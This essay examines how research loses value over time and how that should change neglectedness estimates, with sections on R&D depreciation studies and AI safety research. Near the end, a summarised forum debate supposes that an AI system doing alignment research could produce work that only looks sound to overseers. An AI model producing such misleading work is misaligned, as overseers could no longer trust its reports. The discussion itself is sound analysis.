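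The evidence for this model over constant decay is weak. Bitzer and Stephan compare the two on the same industry data. When they control for research by other industries in the same country, an industry's own research has a statistically significant effect on its output with their stock, but no longer does with the standard one. In one set of estimates, however, the effects are similar in size, at 0.007 with the standard stock and 0.006 with the new one. The new estimate is more precise but is significant only at the 10 per cent level.

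The model also excludes sudden changes of paradigm. Bitzer and Stephan keep θ constant because, they argue, most industrial research improves existing products and major breakthroughs are rare. They also keep it below 1, so no piece of research can displace more than its own amount. In the running example, the stock at year 20 is about 310, and θ would have to be about 3 that year for one year's research to wipe it all out.

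One way to combine creative destruction with shocks is to suppose that each researcher-year has a small chance p of producing a new paradigm. In a field of I researchers, the shock rate is then pI, and the average stock is I/(pI), or 1/p, regardless of the field's size. With p at 0.0015, fields of 100 and 200 researchers both average 667 researcher-years of surviving work, because the larger field builds its stock twice as fast but also destroys it twice as often.

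This would make extra researchers useless in the long run if progress depended only on the surviving stock. But people usually adopt a new paradigm because it works better, and a stock measured in researcher-years leaves out that improvement. If each new paradigm adds a fixed amount b to progress, a field gains pIb a year from new paradigms, and doubling the number of researchers doubles that gain.

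A field's own effort doesn't make a shock from outside more likely. Sam Bowman, then at New York University, remembered GPT-3 as a model that didn't really come from the language-processing community. For a field in that position, h is independent of I, so extra researchers do raise the average stock.

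## What neglectedness should measure when old work loses value

People in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, often compare problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. A problem looks promising if solving it would do a lot of good, if extra effort would make real progress on it, and if few people are working on it already. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, published by a charity that gives career advice, defines the three factors as ratios:

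importance = good done / share of the problem solved

tractability = share of the problem solved / percentage increase in resources

neglectedness = percentage increase in resources / extra person or dollar

Multiplying them cancels the middle terms and leaves the good done per extra person or dollar.

The reason to think that neglected problems are better comes from logarithmic returns, not from the product of importance, tractability and neglectedness, which equals the marginal good of more resources by definition. Suppose that R resources do u(R) of good, and that solving the whole problem would do u_total. Commenters on Kwa (2022), *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, wrote importance as u_total, tractability as R u′(R)/u_total and neglectedness as 1/R. If u(R) = a log R, then u′(R) = a/R, so tractability is a/u_total and only neglectedness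 depends on R. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* reaches the same result by writing total impact as importance × tractability × log R and differentiating.

Kwa uses this to argue that tractability varies less than people think. If a baseline problem has a 10 per cent chance of being solved each time resources double, a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same 10 per cent chance. Few solvable problems are that hard. A problem ten times more tractable would almost certainly be solved after one doubling, which is rare. Most problems are therefore within a factor of 100 of each other in tractability. The resources going to them vary far more than that, so R often strongly affects the final ranking.

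### Which resources count

In practice, R usually means this year's effort. 80,000 Hours scores a problem's neglectedness by the current annual spending on it or the number of full-time staff working on it. By this measure, factory farming, which gets under $100 million a year, is over 1,000 times more neglected than global health, which gets about $300 billion. EA Forum's *Neglectedness* also defines the term by the resources "currently allocated" to a problem.

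In Cotton-Barratt's model, however, returns diminish because of all the work done so far, whether this year or 30 years ago. *Against neglectedness*, a critique of the framework, therefore takes R to be the resources already used. Future work matters too if it will arrive before anyone needs the results. 80,000 Hours acknowledges this but has no general way to allow for it.

The formula V = a log S provides one. An extra unit of effort τ years before a deadline is worth a e^(−δτ)/S(T), which we can rewrite as a/R with

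R = S + ∫ I(s) e^(δs) ds

Here S is today's surviving stock, s is the number of years from now, and the integral runs from 0 to τ. Past effort counts for less than its original amount. A unit of future effort counts for more than a unit spent today, because it will have lost less of its value by the deadline.

If people need the results now, the integral disappears and R is the surviving stock S. If δ is zero, R is all effort up to the deadline, or cumulative effort C if the deadline is now. If δ is large, S is close to I/δ for any field whose effort has been fairly steady lately. Dividing by δ doesn't change the ranking of fields with the same depreciation rate, so for those fields we can just count current effort.

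### Two fields

Suppose Field A had 1,000 researchers for ten years, and all of them left 20 years ago. Field B has had 100 researchers for the last ten years. Both fields have the same a, and δ is 0.15. (Both fields are invented, and the figures for them follow from the formulas.)

| Measure | Field A | Field B | More crowded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative effort | 10,000 | 1,000 | A, by a factor of 10 |
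| Surviving stock | 258 | 518 | B, by a factor of 2 |
| Current effort | 0 | 100 | B, by an infinite factor |

Field A had a stock of 5,179 researcher-years when its researchers left, and 20 years of depreciation have removed 95 per cent of it. If people need the results now, an extra researcher-year is worth 3.9 thousandths of *a* in Field A and 1.9 thousandths in Field B.

On the scale that 80,000 Hours uses for staff, where two points stand for a factor of ten, Field B scores 8 and Field A scores the maximum of 12, which makes Field A 100 times as neglected. 80,000 Hours is reluctant to give such high scores and assumes that every problem receives at least $1 million a year unless a thorough search shows otherwise, which would lower Field A's score to 10. Field A would be only 0.6 points ahead if the scale measured surviving stock, and two points behind if it measured cumulative effort.

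The ratio of A's stock to B's is 10e^(−20δ), so the answer depends heavily on δ.

| Depreciation rate | Stock of A | Stock of B | More crowded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1,000 | A, 10 times |
| 2% | 6,075 | 906 | A, 6.7 times |
| 5% | 2,895 | 787 | A, 3.7 times |
| 11.5% | 594 | 594 | equal |
| 15% | 258 | 518 | B, 2.0 times |
| 30% | 8 | 317 | B, 40 times |

A funder who thinks δ is between 5 and 15 per cent can't tell which field is more crowded, even with perfect records of who worked on what and when.

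Now suppose the deadline is ten years away, Field B keeps its 100 researchers and Field A stays empty. B's future work adds 2,321 to its R, which rises to 2,839, while A's R is still 258. Field B is therefore 11 times as crowded as Field A. But if 100 people were about to move into Field A, its R would be 2,579, close to B's. For a deadline this far off, the number of people who will work in a field over the next decade matters more than the number who worked there in the past.

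A report from the Future of Humanity Institute (2015) reaches the related conclusion that funders who don't know when the deadline will be should give early deadlines more weight than their probability and importance alone would suggest. People will have done less work by an early deadline, so extra work is worth more. Depreciation strengthens this argument for work done today. In Field B, an extra researcher-year now is worth about ten times as much for a deadline in five years as for one in 20. Without depreciation, it would be worth only twice as much.

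### What yearly effort leaves out

Defining neglectedness by yearly effort can still give the right answer, as long as tractability is also measured against yearly effort. Raising this year's effort by 1 per cent adds 0.01I to the stock and so 0.01aI/S to progress. Tractability is then proportional to I/S, which is 0.19 in Field B and zero in Field A, so for Field A the formula multiplies infinite neglectedness by zero tractability. *Against neglectedness* makes a similar objection about problems nobody has worked on, for which a percentage increase in resources is undefined.

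It is a mistake to measure neglectedness by yearly effort while assuming that tractability is about the same everywhere. Kwa's argument for similar tractability applies when R is the quantity inside the logarithm, which yearly effort is not. The error is often small. At δ = 0.15, the ratio of yearly effort to stock (I/S) is 0.15 in an old field of constant size, 0.40 in a field that has long grown at 25 per cent a year, and 1.08 in a field of constant size that is one year old. These ratios differ by a factor of about seven at most, which is small compared with a 1,000-fold difference in spending. But the error has no upper limit in fields that people have recently left.

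If two fields have long grown at the same rate g and have the same δ, a funder comparing how crowded they are gets the same ratio from every measure. Cumulative effort and the surviving stock are then the same multiples of current effort in both fields, and S/C is g/(g + δ). If the growth continues, future effort up to a shared deadline is also the same multiple of current effort in both.

Cumulative effort and surviving stock can rank fields differently when the fields grow at different rates. Suppose δ is 0.15 in two long-established fields. The first has a cumulative effort of 4,000 researcher-years and grows at 3 per cent a year, while the second has 2,000 and grows at 25 per cent. The first is twice as crowded by cumulative effort, but its surviving stock is only 667 researcher-years, against 1,250 for the second. Yearly effort, at 120 against 500, gives the right order but exaggerates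 the difference.

A funder comparing fields with different depreciation rates needs to know how long new work will last as well as how much old work survives. Suppose two fields both grow at 5 per cent. The first has a cumulative effort of 3,000 and a δ of 0.15, so its stock is 750. The second has a cumulative effort of 2,000 and a δ of 0.05, so its stock is 1,000. The first field is less crowded, so extra work there is worth more if people need it now. But that work also goes out of date faster, so for any deadline more than about three years away, an extra unit is worth more in the second field.

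### When yearly effort is the right measure

Counting current staff is the right way to measure neglectedness for someone choosing a career if the field stays the same size and the deadline is far enough away, because an extra researcher who stays is eventually worth about a/I.

Current effort also works for some one-off grants. Suppose a field brings benefits of a log S every year and its effort and stock both grow at rate g. After t years, a share e^(−δt) of the extra unit survives in a stock that is e^(gt) times as large. Without discounting, its total value is

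a / (S (g + δ)) = a/I

because S equals I/(g + δ).

*Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems* gives an estimate of this form for nuclear fusion. It puts spending at $5 billion and the benefit of success at $1,000 billion. The benefit makes sense as a yearly figure, at a little over 1 per cent of the world economy. The estimate assumes a 50 per cent chance of success by the time people have spent 100 times as much as today. In the notation used here, a is 0.5 × $1,000 billion / ln 100, or about $109 billion. Dividing a by $5 billion gives $22 of benefit for every dollar.

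If spending has grown steadily and the funder doesn't discount the future, that answer needs no correction for depreciation. If growth and the discount rate are both 5 per cent, the value would be $17 per dollar with δ at 0.15 and $11 without depreciation.

### What other funders know

Under logarithmic returns, additional work in a given field is worth less as the field gets more crowded. This doesn't guarantee that the less crowded of two fields is the better choice, because the fields may differ in other ways and other funders may know about those differences.

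If every funder had the same values, knew a and S for every field, and always gave where the next dollar would do the most good, they would keep giving until a/S, the value of an extra unit of stock, was the same in every field they supported. A field with three times the a would then have three times the stock, and crowdedness would be useless for choosing between funded fields. Unfunded fields would be worse, since every funder would have considered them and declined. Real funders are less well informed than this, but the more they know, the less a donor can learn from crowdedness.

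In *Neglectedness and impact* (80,000 Hours, 2014), Paul Christiano starts from a similar equilibrium, where society spreads its spending until every investment earns the same return by society's own values. A donor who values some outcome K times as much as society does should then expect K times the return from investing in it, which is no advantage if K is 1. For example, someone who cares about animal suffering ten times as much as the average person should find work against it about ten times as effective as other investments.

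Christiano limits the claim to opportunities that society almost takes up. An idea that society has never seriously considered may be arbitrarily bad.

*Complications in evaluating neglectedness* (Oesterheld, 2017) notes that calling a problem neglected can mean that extra resources would fund more promising projects, that a donor cares about it more than society does, or that few resources currently go to it. Oesterheld argues that the last two are easier to measure but matter only as proxies for the first, and that their relationship to it depends on the scale and shape of each field's returns. Depreciation adds another difficulty, because a field's current resources may be a poor measure of the useful work already in it.

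Other funders' mistakes in counting old work may also give informed donors an advantage. According to *Neglectedness is not enough*, the neglectedness heuristic applies only when a field is neglected for reasons unrelated to its relevance or tractability. A mistake in counting old work would be such a reason. If other funders judge by cumulative effort and δ is 0.15, they will avoid Field A even though extra work there is worth twice as much as in Field B. It's unclear how common this mistake is. Funders who look only at yearly spending make the opposite mistake and will consider a field completely neglected the year after everyone has left it.

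### Too few people to get started

Very neglected fields may have increasing returns at first. Šimčikas (2020), in *A cause can be too neglected*, describes looking into the welfare of baitfish and of rodents fed to pet snakes, which seemingly nobody was working on. Newcomers to such causes have no earlier research to build on, and must start organisations staffed by beginners and interest donors who have never heard of the problem. A commenter on Kwa's article had a similar experience with adaptation to extreme heat, finding no organisations that could take the money.

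The formula V = a log(1 + S/S₀) doesn't capture this, because in it the first unit of work is always worth the most. One that does is

V = (a/2) log(1 + (S/S₀)²)

which behaves like the plain logarithm when S is large. With S₀ at 100 researcher-years, an extra unit is worth nothing in an empty field, 1.0 thousandths of *a* when the stock is 10 and 5.0 thousandths when it is 100. After that its value falls, to 3.4 thousandths in Field A and 1.9 in Field B. Field A is still the better choice because enough of its old work survives, but without new researchers its stock will drop below 100 in about six years.

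Depreciation makes it harder for small fields to get started. Maintaining a stock of 100 at δ = 0.15 takes 15 researchers. A field of ten would level off at 67, and a field of 20 would need about nine years to reach 100. If nothing went out of date, ten people would reach 100 in ten years and 20 people in five. A donor who can pay for only a few people may therefore do better to fund an established field, even when a larger donor should start a new one. A commenter on Šimčikas's post suggests measuring neglectedness for an investment of a given size, which would account for this difference.

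Donny Feng (2026) argues that increasing returns can continue even in well-funded fields. Global investment in renewable energy, mostly solar, reached a record $386 billion in the first half of 2025, but solar still supplies only about 7 per cent of the world's electricity. Feng expects further investment to lower costs and encourage spending on grids and storage. However, solar deployment is rather different from research, and the cost of panels can keep falling under diminishing returns, with each extra dollar lowering it by less.

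Šimčikas considers set-up costs only a minor argument against new causes, partly because trying one shows whether it is promising.

### Fields that people have left

Field A looks attractive partly because everyone left, but they may have left because nothing more was worth finding, in which case its *a* is zero. Since Field A's estimated advantage is only two to one, extra work there has the higher expected value, for immediate use, only if the chance of this is below 50 per cent. It wouldn't take very strong evidence to reverse the choice.

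Old failures can be informative even if the old work is useless. Suppose that Field A was trying to produce a single result, such as a vaccine, that requires a certain stock of knowledge, and that partial progress is worth nothing. *Against neglectedness* calls such cases "clustered value problems". Field A's stock reached 5,179 without success, so the result must need more than that, and rebuilding the stock from 258 to 5,000 would achieve nothing. A new team of 100 would never get the stock above 667. In this case the surviving stock is a misleading measure of how promising the field is. But the old failure is weaker evidence if better tools have since made the result easier to reach, and better tools may well be why the old work went out of date.

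The surviving stock is also the wrong measure if earlier researchers used up the easy problems permanently, as in the depreciating-results model. Extra work for immediate use is then worth *a*/*C*, which is *a*/10,000 in Field A and *a*/1,000 in Field B. A funder considering an abandoned field should therefore find out whether it has easy problems again.

Todd (2024), in *Nuclear security seems like an interesting funding gap*, reports that the MacArthur Foundation's withdrawal from the field in 2020 cut philanthropic funding from $50 million to $30 million a year. Measured by yearly spending, nuclear security immediately became two-thirds more neglected. The surviving stock shrinks more slowly. If funding had long been steady and the depreciation rate δ is 0.15, the stock would have fallen from $333 million to $273 million after four years, and an extra dollar would be worth 22 per cent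 more than before the cut.

One commenter on the post argued that Todd gave too little weight to past effort, since preventing nuclear war was a top global priority for decades and much of the resulting expertise and policy remains. Todd agreed that people often overlook cumulative resources, and thought this favoured AI safety because it is a much newer field. The strength of that point depends on the depreciation rate, δ. By 2024, a year of work from 1991 would count for 19 per cent of its original amount at 5 per cent depreciation, but less than 1 per cent at 15 per cent. Treaties and institutions may last longer than technical research, so the lower rate seems more plausible for at least part of the work on preventing nuclear war.

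The commenters also disagreed about why MacArthur left. When SoGive, which advises donors, consulted experts in 2020, a minority thought the foundation had seen too little impact for its money. Another commenter replied that the evaluation behind this view covered only a programme on weapons-usable nuclear material, and that MacArthur left because of internal politics and shifting priorities. If that is right, its departure is weak evidence against the rest of the field. Todd still thinks tractability is the main argument against funding the field.

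### Work done elsewhere

A count of effort also depends on what counts as part of the field. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Todd's post, estimated that total spending on preventing nuclear war was about $4 billion a year, so losing all philanthropic funding would reduce it by only about 1 per cent. Todd replied that only philanthropists can fund some important work, such as lobbying. A dollar of defence spending may therefore be a poor substitute for a dollar of grants. If so, adding them together makes the field look more crowded than it is for a donor.

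Research on ageing has the opposite problem. 80,000 Hours notes that little money goes directly to preventing the causes of ageing, but that most of the progress probably comes from biomedical research with other aims. It therefore counts only direct effort in neglectedness and lowers the tractability score if others are doing much of the useful work. *ITN 201* (2025), a guide to rough estimates of this kind, warns that people sometimes define a problem broadly when judging its importance and narrowly when counting its resources, which makes it look like a higher priority than it is.

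Choosing between S and C for a field's own effort also matters less when the field benefits from outside work. Suppose Fields A and B can each draw on 2,000 surviving researcher-years of work done elsewhere. Their total stocks are then 2,258 and 2,518, so B is only 12 per cent more crowded than A, whereas without the outside work it was twice as crowded.

Adding different kinds of resource together can be misleading too. *A formalization of negelectness and it's implications* (2021) gives an example with two fields in which output is 100 times the square root of the product of labour and capital. One has 10 units of labour and 100 of capital, and the other has 30 of each. The first has almost twice the total resources, but an extra unit of labour there adds about 158 units of output, compared with 50 in the second, so someone deciding where to work would choose the first.

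## How fast research goes out of date

The ranking of Fields A and B depends on the depreciation rate, as does the value of most grants made long before a deadline. The only figures for AI safety research are guesses. Economists have estimated the rate since the 1980s, but almost always for commercial R&D, and their estimates range from below zero to nearly 100 per cent a year.

### The 15 per cent convention

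The usual depreciation rate of 15 per cent a year goes back to Griliches and is more a convention than a measurement. It has stayed in use because, as Hall notes, estimated elasticities hardly depend on it.

Statistical offices also need a depreciation rate now that they count R&D as investment. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, recommends that countries without better information assume a ten-year life, which corresponds to about 20 per cent a year. Britain's Office for National Statistics uses 16 per cent for every industry.

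Britain's statistics office surveyed 1,701 firms in 2011 and 2012 about how long their R&D lasts, and the median answer was six years. But *Depreciation of Business R&D Capital* (Li and Hall, 2016) reports that when the same person answered twice for the same company, the two answers differed by 3.9 years on average, so most firms apparently don't know how long their R&D lasts.

### Sales and share prices

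Hall tried to infer the depreciation rate of R&D from the behaviour of firms and investors, using data on American manufacturers from 1974 to 2003. One method estimates how much R&D contributes to a firm's sales, and from that what an extra dollar of R&D stock earns. It assumes that firms invest until those earnings just cover a normal return plus depreciation. Subtracting an assumed normal return from the estimated earnings then gives the depreciation rate.

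Hall estimated how fast R&D depreciates by comparing its contribution with that of ordinary capital. She assumed that ordinary capital depreciates at 10 per cent and that the normal return is the Treasury bill rate plus 5 percentage points. For the whole period, she estimated a depreciation rate of −6 per cent a year, which, taken literally, means that research gained value as it aged.

The other method uses share prices. At 15 per cent depreciation, the firm that spends $40 million a year on R&D, with spending growing at 5 per cent, has an R&D stock of $200 million. If investors value that stock at only $120 million, more of the old research must have gone out of date than the 15 per cent rule allows. Spending divided by the stock equals g + δ, and 40/120 is 0.33, so the implied δ is 28 per cent. Hall's own formula also adjusts for the timing of the measurements within the year. The average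 in Hall's data was also 28 per cent, and the estimates for different periods ran from about 20 to 40 per cent.

The share-price method at least ranks industries sensibly. Its estimated depreciation rates were roughly 15 per cent for drugs and medical instruments. For computers and scientific instruments they were 30 per cent or more for most of the period, and reached almost 50 per cent in the mid-1980s, when personal computers were driving older manufacturers out of business.

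Hall's main explanation for the gap between the methods is that firms cannot change their R&D quickly, while both methods assume that firms already have as much R&D as they want. If firms in the 1970s expected research to become more productive, they would have started building laboratories early. Their R&D would then have earned too little at the time to cover any depreciation, so the sales method would give a negative depreciation rate. This would distort estimates from share prices less, because investors look ahead. However, investors may also value R&D less because it is risky, which would affect share prices in the same way as depreciation.

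Hall calls the assumptions behind these calculations heroic and doesn't claim to have resolved the conflict. The −6 per cent estimate probably deserves less weight, because δ is hard to infer from sales when R&D grows at about the rate of interest. She concludes that the private rate is probably above 15 per cent and varies a good deal.

### Rates for separate industries

Li and Hall later estimated depreciation rates for ten American industries that do a lot of R&D. In their model, R&D raises a firm's profit rate, with diminishing returns, and the extra profit then shrinks by a fixed percentage each year. They look for the rate at which each industry's actual spending from 1987 to 2007 would have been the most profitable choice. They assume research starts to pay after two years and earns 8.9 per cent, the average return on all assets of American non-financial companies.

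The table gives their main estimates and a second set that allows for the possibility that good sales lead firms to spend more on R&D.

| Industry | Main estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceuticals | 11.2% | 14.5% |
| Communication equipment | 19.2% | 23.9% |
| Semiconductors | 22.6% | 31.3% |
| Scientific research and development | 29.5% | 32.0% |
| Software | 30.8% | 33.5% |
| Instruments | 32.9% | 23.2% |
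| Aerospace | 33.9% | 26.3% |
| Computers | 36.3% | 27.8% |
| Computer system design | 48.9% | 25.1% |
| Motor vehicles | 73.3% | 33.1% |

Pharmaceuticals have the lowest rate in both columns, which makes sense because patents protect drugs unusually well. The figure for motor vehicles is harder to believe, since carmakers surely don't lose three-quarters of their useful knowledge every year. It is so high because American carmakers had negative returns during the period, and when an industry earns much less than the assumed 8.9 per cent, the shortfall is counted as depreciation in the model. When Li and Hall assume a return of 1 per cent instead, the rate for motor vehicles drops to 11.9 per cent and the rate for aerospace to 6.3 per cent.

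The other figures are also less precise than they look. A further set of checks in the same paper, labelled as using the same two-year lag and 8.9 per cent return, gives 40.0 per cent for software and 27.7 per cent for motor vehicles. Estimates from earlier studies vary even more. For drugs, Li and Hall list estimates of −11 per cent (from Hall's sales method), 41 per cent and 88 to 100 per cent.

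Changes in an industry's depreciation rate over time may be more informative than its level. Li and Hall repeated the calculation for overlapping five-year periods and found that the rate for semiconductors fell after 2000, around the time that progress in microprocessors slowed. If δ depends on how fast a field is progressing, it should be high for AI research.

### Asking inventors

Australian data give a much lower rate. A 2007 survey asked inventors who had applied for Australian patents between 1986 and 2005 how much their invention had earned in sales and licence fees, and what price they would accept for it. *Econometric Evidence on the R&D Depreciation Rate* (de Rassenfosse and Jaffe, 2017) uses the answers to calculate how much of each invention's total value was still to come, counting 30 per cent of sales as profit.

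Suppose a ten-year-old invention has earned $600,000 in profit on $2 million in sales, and its owner would sell it for $1 million. The remaining $1 million is 62.5 per cent of the $1.6 million total, so the invention has lost 4.7 per cent of its value a year.

A study of 2,259 patent applications found that inventions lost 8 to 9 per cent of their value a year in the first two years, and between 1 and 5 per cent a year after that. (The paper's introduction gives 10 to 15 per cent for the early fall, which may be a total for both years.) In one of the study's preferred estimates, the later rate is 2.3 per cent, and about 69 per cent of an invention's value is left after ten years. At 15 per cent a year, only 22 per cent would be left.

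This method needs no assumption about normal returns, but it relies on owners to value their own inventions, and people tend to overvalue things they have made. If the asking prices were 50 per cent too high, the preferred estimates would rise to between 2.6 and 3.7 per cent. The result also depends on which inventions are in the sample. Leaving out the youngest and oldest raises the estimate for unpatented inventions from 2.6 to 5.1 per cent in one version and from 2.1 to 2.9 per cent in another. An invention good enough for a patent application may well outlast the average piece of R&D, since much R&D goes into the details of one product.

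Even so, none of these corrections brings the rate near 15 per cent. Studies of patent renewals, which estimate an invention's earnings from whether its owner keeps paying the yearly fee, have produced rates between 2 and 27 per cent. In the Australian survey, 54 per cent of the inventions whose patents had lapsed were still worth more than $100,000 to their owners, which suggests that renewals are an imperfect guide to an invention's value.

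### A firm's loss and everyone's loss

All these rates measure how quickly an idea stops making money for its owner, which is why Griliches expected them to be higher than the rate at which research loses its value to society. Suppose a firm finds a way to make batteries for 10 per cent less and earns an extra $10 million a year. Three years later, every competitor has copied the method, prices have fallen and the extra profit has gone. For the firm, the research has depreciated completely. But batteries still cost 10 per cent less to make, and more factories now use the method, so its value to society has probably risen.

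The Australian data show roughly how much of the private loss comes from copying. In one set of estimates by de Rassenfosse and Jaffe, an unpatented invention in the baseline group of industries loses 4.2 per cent a year if a company owns it and 2.6 per cent otherwise. A patent lowers either rate by 1.4 percentage points. If patents stopped all copying and had no other effect, copying would account for between a third and just over half of the loss on unpatented inventions.

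The true share could be higher, because patents don't stop all copying. Inventors who doubted that their patent would protect them saw no clear benefit from it. The share could also be lower, because patents may discourage rivals from developing improvements. Examiners may also refuse a patent when similar technology already exists, and such an invention would have lost value quickly even with a patent.

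Social depreciation isn't always slower than private depreciation. De Rassenfosse and Jaffe note that a new idea can make an old one technically obsolete while the old product goes on selling. A company might, for example, earn steady profits from a drug long after researchers have stopped learning anything from how it works. Some evidence also counts against a large gap between the two rates. Depreciation estimates for whole industries should be lower than those for single firms, because they include some of the benefits that spill over from one firm to another, but they are not clearly lower in the earlier studies that de Rassenfosse and Jaffe review.

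Measuring the social rate directly is difficult. Hall's two methods and the model of Li and Hall all depend on firms earning roughly a normal return. Hall, Mairesse and Mohnen note that the social return to R&D isn't tied to the cost of capital in this way, so economists can't use these methods to measure the social rate.

A funder of AI safety is in the same position as society, because it doesn't matter who benefits from a safety technique. If every AI company copies it, the research has succeeded. Commercial research loses value partly because competitors copy it, and that part of depreciation doesn't apply to safety work. This is a reason to expect a lower δ than the 20 to 40 per cent that share prices imply. Safety research still loses value when better technology replaces it, and in AI that loss could be large.

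### How machine-learning papers age

Citations can show how research ages without data on profits. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) compares the ages of the works cited by different groups of 2025 papers. Papers on reward models, which are used to train other AI models by scoring their answers, cite works that are 3.6 years old on average, and 62.2 per cent of their citations are to papers less than two years old. For papers on evaluation metrics, an older subject, the average is 5.0 years and the share is 46.8 per cent.

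These ages are not half-lives, because a growing literature looks young even if nothing in it goes out of date. Suppose the number of papers grows at a rate g, and the chance that a new paper cites any particular old one falls at a rate δ. The average age of a cited paper is then

1/(g + δ)

If the papers cited are 3.6 years old on average, the literature's growth rate (g) and the depreciation rate (δ) add up to 28 per cent a year. The share of citations to papers under two years old implies a sum of 49 per cent. The two figures differ because a minority of much older papers raises the average age. If the literature on reward models were growing at 25 per cent a year, δ could be anywhere from 3 to 24 per cent. Growth makes depreciation hard to estimate from citations for much the same reason as it does with R&D stocks.

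The same problem affects evidence that AI research is speeding up. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the works cited in industry-funded AI papers became steadily younger between 2018 and 2022. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) finds that the time leading computer-vision papers take to collect 100 citations fell from about 1,100 days to 400. A rapid increase in the number of papers could produce both trends, even if old papers stayed as useful as ever.

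A better way to measure how fast research goes out of date is to follow individual papers over time. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) tracks yearly citations to scientific papers that use AI and those that don't. Citations to the AI papers rise faster and, after their peak, fall faster, although they stay higher throughout. However, the comparison uses the change in the number of citations, not the percentage change. If one paper drops from 20 citations a year to 18 and another from 10 to 9, the first has fallen twice as fast by this measure, but both have lost 10 per cent.

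Even a perfect citation count would measure attention, which is only loosely related to usefulness. Researchers rarely cite the origin of a technique that everybody uses, and they may ignore old work that would help them. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* attributes the low citation ages partly to researchers overlooking lessons from before large language models, and partly to new results quickly making benchmarks irrelevant. Both may be true, but researchers can recover an overlooked lesson by reading old papers, whereas they need to replace an irrelevant benchmark.

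### A guess for AI safety

Cook and Corlouer give the only explicit figure for AI safety research. Their funding model assumes a loss of 3 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 1 to 20 per cent. They based this on a guess that between 1 and 30 per cent of the research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if general AI didn't arrive until 2050.

Cook and Corlouer miscalculated the yearly rate. The rate is the natural logarithm of the surviving share, without its minus sign, divided by the number of years. They divided by 38, but there are only 28 years between 2022 and 2050. They also gave the same answer, 12 per cent, for both ends of the range. The corrected figures follow.

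| Share still useful in 2050 | Rate over 38 years | Rate over 28 years |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.2% | 4.3% |
| 1% | 12.1% | 16.4% |

Their guess about language models therefore implies a rate between 4 and 16 per cent, and the 3 per cent they chose is below that range. At 3 per cent a year, 43 per cent of the work would still be useful in 2050, which is more than their most optimistic guess. The middle of the corrected range is about 10 per cent, which gives a half-life of less than 7 years instead of 23.

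The 3 per cent rate still seems too low, even though the model applies it to more than papers about language models. Cook and Corlouer's stock of research also includes skilled researchers and AI models that are safe to use, which may keep their value for longer. But if language-model research loses 10 per cent of its value a year, about 40 per cent of the whole stock would have to keep its full value until 2050 to match the total left by a 3 per cent rate. That seems too much to expect, if only because researchers retire.

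In an alternative version of the model, Cook and Corlouer distinguish work that helps immediately, such as building safety ideas into current systems, from skills, trust and some kinds of knowledge, which can grow. They guess that the immediate work loses value at a continuous rate of 0.5 a year, which leaves 61 per cent after one year and 8 per cent after five.

For the field as a whole, a depreciation rate of 10 per cent is probably a better starting point than 3. But it is the same guess with the arithmetic corrected, and nobody has tested it against what happened to older safety research. Their interval of 1 to 20 per cent better reflects how little anyone knows.

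### Will a new paradigm make current safety work useless?

A yearly percentage may also be the wrong way to describe the loss if most of it will come from a single change in how people build AI. In a 2025 forum discussion, two writers disagreed about how likely this is.

The sceptic of current work argued that research fields nearly always have a big, hard central problem, and that if the current paradigm can't solve it, progress on smaller problems within that paradigm is unlikely to carry over to one that can. The sceptic thought deep learning had already solved its central problems, leaving only smaller ones, but that AI safety had not. They also thought it extremely obvious that a change of paradigm would come before superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

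The defender of current work agreed that such changes can invalidate much research, but saw progress as more continuous. Most productive work is on small problems. Researchers in deep learning often failed to notice that someone had already solved the central problem, so it can be reasonable to bet on existing methods before anyone knows whether they are enough.

They differed most over what happens when AI systems can do the research themselves. The defender doubted that a new paradigm would be needed before then. If existing methods can make those systems trustworthy, people can hand the remaining work to them, and it matters much less whether today's human research applies to whatever comes later.

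The sceptic replied that handing over the work safely is already the core of the problem. An AI system may produce research that looks fine on a quick review but would fail on more powerful systems, and people who don't understand the problem well won't notice. They also need to know that the AI systems their AI builds will be safe, as will every later generation those systems build.

The defender thought that people could decide whether to trust an AI system by testing its judgement in other ways, without checking that each piece of its safety research would generalise. With careful work and many experiments, existing methods might reduce the risk from handing over to a superintelligence to perhaps 25 per cent, and possibly much lower. Developers could also choose to keep using deep learning so that the safety tools built for it still worked. The sceptic accepted that somebody could try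 this but thought it very unlikely that anyone would.

Part of this disagreement is about how long the research has to stay useful. Suppose, purely for illustration, that new paradigms arrive at a rate of 10 per cent a year. The chance that none arrives is then 61 per cent over five years but only 14 per cent over twenty. Paradigm changes should therefore worry someone who thinks human research must apply directly to superintelligence much more than someone who thinks it only needs to last until AI can take over the research.

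The rest of the disagreement is about whether people can verify that an AI system is trustworthy without first solving the problem in general, and no measured depreciation rate will settle that. The sceptic's point about research that only looks good is strong, but it doesn't mean all current work will be useless. Methods for catching research that only looks good would be useful at the handover, and people can develop them now.

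### Which kinds of work last

New technology can make safety work obsolete by removing the problem or by changing the solution. In the 1890s, New York had more than 100,000 working horses, and their manure was a serious threat to public health. Cars removed that problem. Collisions remained a problem, but skill in stopping a runaway horse was of no use in designing traffic lights or airbags. In AI, methods for specifying rewards could become unnecessary if future systems don't learn from rewards.

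There seems to be no systematic record of which kinds of AI safety research have stayed useful, but at least one training method clearly has. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and game-playing programs by asking people which of two short clips showed better behaviour. Five years later, OpenAI used the same basic method to train ChatGPT, a very different kind of AI system. The details of the method seem to be replaced every few years, since most of the papers that reward-model researchers now cite are less than two years old.

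Evaluations, which test what AI models can do or how they behave, probably produce some of the results that go out of date fastest. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) is an audit of 40 publications on generative AI. The newest model in each was typically about nine months old at publication, and in most cases at least one of the model families tested already had a successor.

The audit doesn't conclude that these findings were obsolete. A study from 500 days ago may still be the best evidence of an intervention's effect at the time, while a benchmark result from 20 days ago can mislead if it leaves out how the testers set up the model. A finding that a particular model can't do a task goes out of date when a better model arrives, but a good test of that ability may stay useful for much longer if it doesn't become too easy.

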